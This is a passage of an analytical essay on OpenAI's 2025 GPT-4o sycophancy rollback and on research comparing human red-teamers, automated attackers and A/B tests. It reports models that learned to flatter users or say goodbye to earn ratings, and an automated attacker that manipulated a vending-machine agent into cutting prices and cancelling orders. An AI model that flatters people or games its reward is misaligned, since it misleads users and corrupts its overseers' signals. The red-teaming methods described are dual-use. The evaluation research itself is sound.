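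Several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank answer on the primary signal but two points higher on the thumbs signal. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall, and training discourages it. If a change raises that share to 30%, the flattering answer is still 0.1 points behind. A second change of the same size puts it 0.2 points ahead, so training now encourages flattery. A developer who tested each change alone would have seen no problem. These numbers are invented, and the changes to memory and data would have worked differently, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams did conclude they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

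In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its predictions were too easy for GPT-4o to exploit. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. A different rater has less reason to favor an answer that flatters the prompt's writer.

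### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night, because that was the quickest way to reduce the harm. But a system prompt has less influence on a model than training does, and on Monday 28 April the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

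The rollback removed the latest increase in sycophancy, but not all of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and these included the March version the company restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

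### Why the favourable results were misleading

The automated evaluations were favourable because none of them tested for this fault. The A/B test did measure how people responded to the new behaviour, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred this candidate's answers to those of its rivals and were more likely to come back to it daily. The research on raters suggests that people often enjoy agreement, so this kind of fault can increase approval.

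The A/B test was also poorly suited to revealing flaws in the training, because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a model learns in training to earn thumbs up by flattering people, it will also do well on a test that counts thumbs up. A larger test would only have measured this misleading approval more precisely. Meta had the same problem when its chatbot learned to say goodbye because goodbyes earned hearts.

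The model did very well in the A/B test but drew complaints within hours of its release, probably partly because of scale. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. If one in 1,000 users disliked the flattery enough to complain, that would be 500,000 people after release but only 100 in a test group of 100,000, too few to move an average. After release, people could also post their conversations online. Seeing ChatGPT praise a stranger's soggy cereal lets users recognise flattery that they may take as a fair assessment when the praise is for their own business plan.

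OpenAI says that the expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. A complaint about tone is easy to dismiss as a matter of taste, especially if the testers can't say how often the problem occurs or whom it might hurt.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had said the update felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the decision-makers knew about it, they had more than a vague feeling to consider.

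### The decision as a calculation

OpenAI considered holding back the update because of the testers' subjective warnings alone, but decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. Willison (2025) called putting the evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the vibe checks the biggest miss. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, can help check whether launching was a mistake given what OpenAI knew at the time.

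All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious behavioural fault. Expert testers warn about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones, so a warning is four times likelier if there is a fault. Users in the A/B test approve of 92% of the faulty updates and 80% of the sound ones, because the faults in question are often pleasant. The odds of a fault, given both a warning and approval, are then

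$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.80}{0.20}\times\frac{0.92}{0.80}\approx 0.51$$

or a probability of about 34%. Put another way, of 1,000 updates, 100 are faulty, and about 74 of those get both a warning and users' approval. So do 144 of the 900 sound ones. The good automated evaluations don't appear in the calculation because, without a test for sycophancy, they were about equally likely either way.

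The warning alone would have given 31%, so users' approval slightly raises the probability of a fault. If a company instead treats approval as reassuring and assumes that users would approve of only 20% of faulty updates, the last fraction becomes 0.20/0.80, which cancels the testers' warning and returns the probability to 10%. OpenAI's decision to launch would have been reasonable if its A/B test had been able to detect the fault.

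The result also depends on how often the testers raise false alarms:

| Share of sound updates that testers warn about | Chance of a serious fault after a warning and A/B approval |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 11% |

In the last row, the testers warn about 80% of all updates, good or bad. Their warning is worthless because the resulting 11% is almost the same as the starting figure. Lambert quotes a rule from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." The table shows that this advice is safe only if the people supplying the anecdotes don't complain about good and bad updates alike.

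Other assumptions could raise or lower the 34% estimate. A false alarm is probably less likely if the testers name a specific fault that the company's rules forbid. Starting with a 20% chance that the update is faulty, instead of 10%, would give 53%. OpenAI had some reason to be worried before the launch, because in March Altman and other leaders received several strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the calculation also assumes that the warning and the approval are independent once we know whether the update is faulty. A sound update that only makes the model warmer could both please users and annoy testers, in which case 34% is too high.

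If a delay does a fixed amount of harm, a one-in-three chance of a fault makes waiting worthwhile when a faulty release would do more than about three times as much. At 17%, it would have to do about six times as much. That condition is easy to meet for a model with hundreds of millions of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases indicate how serious the consequences of a model that validates everything could be. They don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, still less that the April update did, since it was public for only a few days.

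### Whether testers' taste should stop a launch

A serious objection to letting vague impressions block a launch is that a few employees may then be able to impose their taste on everyone else. The April case may also be a biased example, because companies publish long explanations of ignored warnings only when the warnings prove right. Lambert raises the possibility that the withdrawn model was a far better assistant for most interactions and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

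Later events showed how far users' tastes can differ from what a company thinks is good for them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for a time. When it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it daily, but they protested, partly because they found its successor cold, as Fortune (2026) reported. Some of these people may have been dependent on the model. Others may have just liked its warmth, and employees with different tastes have no special authority to overrule them.

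The objection is much weaker against a warning that delays a launch than against one that cancels it. OpenAI could have spent a few days writing prompts in which users proposed bad ideas, then compared the new model's answers with the old one's. If such a test caught 90% of faulty updates and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones, a bad result would raise the probability of a fault from 34% to 82%, and a good result would lower it to about 5%. The company would then rely on the testers' taste only to choose what to investigate, and would base its launch decision on evidence that others can check.

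A developer could also record its testers' warnings and compare them with what happens later, to estimate the false-alarm rate that matters so much in the table. Testers who object to everything would lose influence. This works only if the developer follows up on updates it holds back, because otherwise nobody learns whether those warnings were right. Finally, the company had already written down that its models should not be sycophantic, so the testers in April were applying more than a private preference, and the company could have asked them which rule the model seemed to break.

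### What OpenAI promised

In its May account, OpenAI said it would:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as problems that can block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision
- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, and improve its other automated evaluations and A/B tests
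- sometimes let users opt in to an "alpha" phase before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Its first statement had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose between several personalities.

OpenAI did some of this quickly. It published sycophancy measurements with GPT-5 three months later, and by the autumn users could choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". A week after the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI made the model warmer in response to complaints and said internal tests had found "no rise in sycophancy", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. In April it would have had no launch test to support that statement.

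It is harder to tell whether a tester's impression can now stop a launch. Commercial pressure remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The people responsible for the product were tracking user retention closely, even if, as Lambert had written in May, the people who train models' behaviour were not thinking about it at all. Personality faults also continued to reach the public, including the overfamiliarity and goblins of November 2025.

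### Measuring sycophancy in GPT-5

For GPT-5, OpenAI had graders score answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two kinds of result for the version that answers without lengthy reasoning. One comes from a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could draw out a bad answer, and the other comes from a random sample of real answers in early A/B tests.

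| Test | Latest GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of messages (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | Down 64% |
| Real answers, free users | Not published | Not published | Down 69% |
| Real answers, paying users | Not published | Not published | Down 75% |

The version of GPT-5 that reasons at length scored 0.040 on the fixed set.

This A/B test improved on the one in April because OpenAI looked for the fault in the answers instead of inferring it from users' approval. The two methods also broadly agree, but the production figures are preliminary and only relative. A fall of 69% could mean a drop from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%, and these would matter very differently to users.

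OpenAI may also have repeated its earlier mistake in a milder form. If the grader that scored answers in training resembles the one used in the tests, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid the kinds of sycophancy the grader detects while flattering people in other ways. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, similarly argues that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement in the short term but more dangerous in the long term, because users won't realise it is happening. It would help to have people who know nothing about the grader check a sample of the answers for this.

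### Launch tests in 2026

OpenAI later tested more directly for the harm that sycophancy can do. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced evaluations for problems such as emotional reliance, after work with more than 170 mental health experts. By March 2026, the company was using long conversations in which a simulated user tries to draw the model into bad behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of the model's messages that complied with policy:

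| Subject | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 83.2% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 94.5% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| Self-harm | 84.5% | 92.0% | 91.1% |

These tests imitate how people come to depend on a chatbot better than single questions do. But they measure policy violations, as a critic of a later OpenAI system card complained in *GPT-5.5*. A model can praise a mediocre novel without violating a safety policy. The GPT-5.3 Instant card has no separate score for sycophancy, and it leaves out what the expert testers thought and how bad a result would have had to be to stop the launch.

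The card describes another disagreement between methods. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm in both fixed and simulated conversations, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers during online experiments. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The online result is stronger evidence than users' approval was in April 2025, because OpenAI was checking for the harm itself. But its strength depends on how many answers OpenAI checked, which the card doesn't state. Williams and colleagues found disallowed self-harm content in roughly 5 of every 100,000 responses from related models. If the rate for GPT-5.3 Instant were similar, the sample-size formula for A/B tests gives about 470,000 responses from each version to detect a doubling.

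Two months later, GPT-5.5 Instant scored somewhat lower on emotional reliance than GPT-5.3 Instant, though the difference was not statistically significant. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) again reports that online experiments showed no increase, and OpenAI again promises to investigate the disparities.

Emotional reliance has also proved hard to forecast from old conversations. Williams and colleagues tested how well their simulation would have predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour. It forecast that the model would encourage unhealthy dependence in 10.6 of every 100,000 responses, slightly below the previous model's 12.6. The real rate was 32.1. The simulation generates only one new response per conversation, so it could miss dependence that builds up gradually. However, the researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns. OpenAI has since made such simulations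 part of its pre-release safety review, where a forecast like this one could give false reassurance.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had better results than its predecessor on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes alignment evaluations that can block a model before employees use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these evaluations as part of tighter security for a model with dangerous hacking abilities. They are therefore a precedent for delaying a model because of a behavioural test, but not evidence that OpenAI would delay one for flattery alone.

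## Experiments that compare testers and instructions

OpenAI's expert testing and its A/B test gave conflicting results for GPT-4o. The experts and the A/B test's users differed in both who they were and what they were doing, so it's unclear from this case which difference mattered. Experiments can separate these influences by changing either the testers or their instructions while keeping the model the same.

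### How instructions change the results

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that relied on machines. They found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways. Four concern the text: how narrowly it defines the subject, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the exercise around it: the testers' expertise, roles and incentives, the system they attack, what they may not do, how they report findings, who judges success, how much time they have, and whether they work at the same time. Time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

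The researchers then ran a simulation to measure the effect of the wording. They started with five real sets of instructions for human testers, including the ones Anthropic gave its crowdworkers in 2022. An AI model rewrote each set to ask for physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only the category, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed named a particular poison.

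This produced 45 sets of instructions. A small open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against five open-weight targets. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results, which another model judged.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
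| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

These differences are large enough to mislead a developer. If the testers' instructions included examples for an old model but not for a new one, the success rate could fall by a third even if the models were equally safe.

The effect of more detailed instructions varied by type of harm. More detail steadily lowered the success rate for physical harm (from 14.6% to 12.5%) and harm to autonomy (from 19.2% to 15.3%). For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, vague requests for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and more specific ones only about 5%, probably because naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals. Specific instructions are still needed despite their lower success rate, because a developer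 has to ask about a particular poison to find out whether its model will help someone make it.

The evidence is stronger for detail than for examples and definitions. Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the level of detail, but whether instructions included examples or definitions depended on which organisation wrote the original. The averages suggest that only two of the five originals had examples, so something else about those two might explain their success. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between the originals, but five is too few to estimate them well.

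Feffer and colleagues also estimate that changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model by a factor of 1.31. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model. That may be true of these five targets, but other models can differ much more. In Gray Swan's contest in late 2025, the success rate was 17 times as high against the weakest model as against the strongest.

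All the attackers in this simulation were AI models, so applying the results to people is an inference. The main patterns held when the researchers used a leading proprietary model as the attacker and then as a target, but this shows only that they extend to another AI model. Language models are sensitive to details of wording and even formatting that a person might not notice. A person can also ask the organisers what they meant, or ignore the examples and try something else. Feffer and colleagues intend their work to motivate studies of human testers, not to replace them.

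### What testers attack and what users complain about

An older study by Google researchers suggests that instructions at least influence which subjects people's attacks cover. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 paid testers randomly generated instructions. Each set named a rule to get the model to break, a kind of use to imitate, and how aggressive to be. Some sets also named a demographic group to target. The researchers sorted the testers' conversations by topic, along with attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers, attacks from a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and conversations that real users had flagged because a model behaved badly.

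The percentages below come from their counts for five of the 20 topics:

| Topic | Flagged by users | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON | *STAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Software and image analysis | 13% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Refusals and questions about AI training | 11% | 3% | 18% | 0.9% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
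| Gender and race bias, women | 2% | 4% | 1% | 25% |

*STAR*'s testers concentrated on bias because their instructions told them to. Anthropic's crowdworkers had a much freer choice of subjects but covered them no more evenly, concentrating on malicious requests. Advice and software together made up 44% of the conversations that users flagged, but less than 1% of conversations in the three red-teaming datasets combined.

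The datasets involved different people and models, so this was not a controlled comparison. *STAR*'s testers, for instance, couldn't upload documents, which ruled out some of what real users do. The figures also count complaints without measuring harm, and a developer may reasonably spend more time on one dangerous request than on many bad recommendations. Still, a company that relied only on these red-teamers would have learned very little about its users' complaints.

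### Testers' background and expertise

*STAR* also included a more controlled comparison. When the instructions named a demographic group, members of that group made half of the attacks and outsiders made the other half. Their success rates did not differ significantly.

Background mattered more when people judged the answers. Members of the targeted group said 45% of the conversations broke the rules against hate speech or stereotypes, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but that doesn't fit its figures for the separate rules.) The difference was clear for hate speech (50% compared with 41%) but not for stereotypes. Members of the group were more likely to object to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge something offensive the user had said.

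Weidinger and colleagues asked two people to judge each conversation and explain their reasons. If the judgements differed widely, a third person read both explanations and then gave their own rating. Keeping the reasons is useful because some disagreements came from the instructions. For example, people disagreed about whether a fictional story containing a stereotype broke the rule.

These results suggest that a developer with few testers from a particular group should use them as judges before using them as attackers. But an attack success rate can't show whether members of the group find different faults from outsiders. Kim and colleagues' study of South Korean graduates can't show this either, because it had no comparison group.

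Professional expertise matters for similar reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes raters who gave the same dangerous content scores up to 100 points apart when only the surface wording changed. People who can't tell whether technical instructions would work may instead judge how alarming they sound. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. Neither finding shows how much a developer would gain by hiring one specialist instead of one generalist at the same cost.

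Some people who build red-teaming tests have little contact with such specialists. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or reuse sets of attack prompts. All had a background in computer science, and none reported working with experts from other fields specifically on red-teaming. One said that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Another, who worked outside his home country, was unsure whether to count prompts about smoking cannabis as harmful because the law there was different.

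The interviewees also described problems that a translated test would miss. Telling a user "that's a good question" is ordinary in English but sounds odd in Korean. When one practitioner asked a model whether long phone use would affect their eyesight, the English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese answer dismissed the worry. Of the 22 interviewees, 19 studied only single prompts, which can't reveal faults that develop over a conversation.

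These practitioners are not typical of the people who test models for large developers. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, whereas OpenAI recruits outside specialists for its red-teaming. The practitioners' choices may still influence companies' tests, because others reuse public prompt sets and the definitions of harm that come with them. Ten interviewees had reused existing sets, and one found that many prompts in a popular set were rewordings of the same request.

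One recent counterexample is *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which evaluates chatbots in conversations about adolescents' mental health. Twelve American clinicians with between two and 26 years of experience helped design its tests. The researchers chose seven of them from over 100 applicants, after a paid trial in which candidates wrote test scenarios and reviewed one another's.

### People against automated attackers

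In 2024, OpenAI reported that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. They have since improved a great deal, but comparing them fairly with people is difficult.

| Study | People's success | Automated success | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 100% of scenarios as a group, 75% for the best individual | 69% | Hundreds of people against one run of the search |
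| Mulla and colleagues, 2025 | 47.6% | 69.5% | Users chose their own method |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 13% | 84% | The human figure may be an average over individual attacks |

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 of other researchers' defences against attacks on language models. More than 500 people entered an online contest to break some of them. The researchers also ran an automated search, which used a language model to revise its attacks based on the results. People and the search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 tries at each.

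A crowd gains from its size. By the detection formula, if each person has a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of 300 people breaks it is 95%. The search was run only once, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have done much better. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. The contest also gave higher scores for shorter attacks, which handicapped the people but not the search.

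Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, instead examined 214,271 attempts on a public website where people solve security puzzles by attacking language models. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But when manual attacks succeeded, they were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged eight.

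Users chose whether to automate, which could affect both comparisons. Someone who can write an attack program is probably more skilled and more determined than a casual visitor. People also have little reason to write one for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes, so the easiest puzzles make manual work look fast. The researchers had to infer from users' behaviour who was automating. They initially labelled any session of ten or fewer requests as manual, so a visitor who gave up after three tries would count as a manual failure.

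Users who relied entirely on automation succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who combined it with manual work. Some in the second group probably tried both methods because the first had failed, so their lower success rate doesn't mean that human involvement reduced their chances.

The largest reported advantage for automation comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes a model trained to attack other models. GPT-Red practised against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it. OpenAI then tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people.

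The technical paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison as one of average success rates. If 13% is an average over individual human attacks, it understates what the contestants achieved together. In many of Nasr and colleagues' challenges, fewer than one submission in ten worked, yet the contestants together broke every scenario the researchers compared. A fairer test would give GPT-Red and a human team the same time or money and count the scenarios each broke.

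GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it could submit only one attack. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. The original contestants could also test attacks before submitting them, so access to the target can't fully explain why the models did better than people. Training and the models' persistence probably helped too.

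Success in fixed scenarios doesn't measure how varied an attacker's findings are. In Nasr and colleagues' study, the automated search tried many approaches, but the researchers noticed none that was completely new. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single model often settled on a narrow type of attack, so they trained GPT-Red against many models. GPT-Red found a type of attack that its developers had not seen before, but people had given it the scenarios and goals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people might find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

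Automated attackers can also have difficulty with new goals. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that an attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal it was trained on and 29% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Without training, the rates were 34% and 21%, so training helped mostly with familiar goals. OpenAI's much larger training run seems to have produced an attacker that performs better in new scenarios, though all of those scenarios involved planting malicious instructions for an agent to read.

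Costs are hard to compare because they arise at different stages. The seven main prizes in Nasr and colleagues' contest totalled $14,600, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned another $200. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. That is a large expense, but OpenAI can now reuse the attacker on each new model. A smaller developer might rent a ready-made tool. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), the builders of one such tool describe a case study in which it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. They say this work usually takes weeks. The tool automatically labelled 232 findings as critical, but somebody would still have to check how many were different faults rather than the same fault in different words.

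### Where automation has replaced people, and where it hasn't

Automated tools now do most of the testing for faults that someone has already described and a program can recognise. For example, they repeat old attacks on a new snapshot of a model. Large tests can also need automated judging, as Gray Swan's contests did.

In more specialised tests, experts may check automated work instead of holding the conversations themselves. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used simulated users with various psychological vulnerabilities to test nine chatbots. An AI judge scored the answers, and licensed clinicians rated a sample with equal shares of answers the judge had rated safe and harmful. The clinicians typically took 22 minutes to rate 16 answers. At that speed, 1,000 answers would take about 23 hours, so checking a sample is more practical than rating every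 answer.

Automated tests can also find problems that people rarely have time to see. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) followed simulated patients over a series of sessions. These patients rated Character.AI highly, but many of them had bad outcomes. Mental health professionals recognized the pattern, and one recalled that early in their own career, clients had liked them but made little progress. This makes the finding more credible, but because the patients were simulated, it needs to be tested with real people before anyone relies on the rates of bad outcomes.

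People have been better at noticing faults that nobody had defined, such as Copilot's misplaced code and OpenAI's goblins. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that only people can assess the full range of ways users might interact with an AI system, partly because a tester can ask whether an answer makes them uncomfortable. That may be too strong. The Copilot and goblin cases don't show that a machine would have failed, because nobody had given a capable AI auditor the same conversations and asked it to report anything odd.

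Combining human testers with automated tools may work better than choosing between them. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), people used a tool that rewrote their attack prompts from the point of view of different characters. The tool's suggestions gave them ideas, and revising a suggestion seemed more productive than inventing another character. But these observations come from 11 people, so they are better treated as an idea to test in a larger study.

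Developers with strong automated attackers still pay human testers. OpenAI says it will use GPT-Red alongside human and third-party red-teaming, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists OpenAI among the partners in Gray Swan's recurring contest. This makes sense even if automated attackers do better than people in most direct comparisons. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted all the saved human attacks from the 2025 contest, but those attacks were fixed. New human attackers can adapt to the model and may try something that GPT-Red never did.

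### Testing the model or the whole product

None of these comparisons shows whether testers are examining the right thing. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that companies concentrate on faults in the model and neglect those that arise when it interacts with other software, users and institutions. Red-teaming began in military planning as a way to challenge assumptions before anyone acted on them. By the time testers attack a finished model, it is too late to ask whether the product should exist or whether people will rely on it too much.

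One proposal is to red-team at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the design stage, for example, a team with varied expertise would ask how users might misuse the system or come to depend on it. During maintenance, it would watch for gradual changes in behaviour. Tests of the model itself would continue, and each kind of testing would help set priorities for the other.

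The paper presents no experiment, so it can't show how many faults model testing misses. But two cases are good evidence for its central point. Microsoft's changes to the Copilot editor and Anthropic's 100-word limit in Claude Code both affected users even though the model stayed the same, so testers who saw only the model would have missed the cause.

Testing a model alone can also exaggerate the danger of the product built on it. Fable 5.1, for example, gave fewer harmful answers with its app's system prompt than without it, and other safeguards may stop some of the rest. A high attack success rate against the model alone is therefore a reason to test the product, but it doesn't measure the product's risk.

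The criticism is less fair to companies that already test complete systems. Microsoft's red team found an outdated video component by examining a whole product, and A/B tests always involve the product that users receive. OpenAI also used GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a working vending machine business in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

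Testing models separately is also practical, because thousands of products may use the same model and its developer can't examine each of them. Fixing a fault in the model can help them all. Majumdar and colleagues don't propose abandoning such tests, but their version of red-teaming is so broad that it covers much of ordinary risk management. A company could spend its whole budget discussing governance and still not find out that its chatbot flatters people. It probably makes sense to test the model for general faults first, then have each company that builds a product on it test the complete product with its likely users.

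### A direct comparison of the three methods

None of the studies above gave the same model to staff, paid testers and users in an A/B test, with comparable budgets. Weidinger and colleagues called in 2024 for systematic comparisons of red-teaming methods, but those comparisons would not include A/B tests.

A useful study would start with one snapshot, inside a finished product, and leave it unchanged until every group had finished. Each method would get the same budget, including employees' salaries, testers' pay, computing and the time of the people who analyse the results. To separate the effect of who tests from the effect of what they do, the researchers would randomly assign both employees and paid testers either to attack the model or to do ordinary work with it:

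| | Attack the model | Do ordinary work with it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Paid testers | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Each group would need several separate teams, because one unusually skilled team could otherwise decide the result. Everyone with the same task would get the same instructions, which the researchers would publish. Meanwhile, an A/B test would compare the snapshot with the previous model. Because the test measures changes in metrics and doesn't directly produce a list of faults, analysts would have a fixed number of hours to examine the metrics and conversations and list the faults they found.

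The researchers would also have to know which faults the snapshot had. They could train some into it, such as a verbal tic, a tendency to praise bad plans, or needless refusals in one language. It would be wrong to plant dangerous faults in a model that unsuspecting users receive. The researchers could have only employees and paid testers look for dangerous faults, and use harmless ones to compare all the methods.

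People who didn't know which method had produced each report would then remove duplicates and rate severity. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests measures for automated attackers that would also work here: the number of confirmed faults per unit of time, the range of categories covered, severity, false alarms, whether a fault can be reproduced, and how much it differs from known ones. Faults that appear after release would reveal some of what every method had missed, and capture-recapture could estimate before release how many faults remain unfound.

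The main obstacle is the number of planted faults needed. Suppose one method finds 60% of them and another finds 40%. With 20 faults, that is 12 against 8, which could easily be luck. If the methods' results are independent, the sample-size formula for A/B tests gives about 94 faults for an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. One model with 94 planted faults would be so strange that testers might behave differently, so the researchers would need to spread the faults over several models. That would be expensive, and a developer would have to be willing to let outsiders see how much its own staff had missed.
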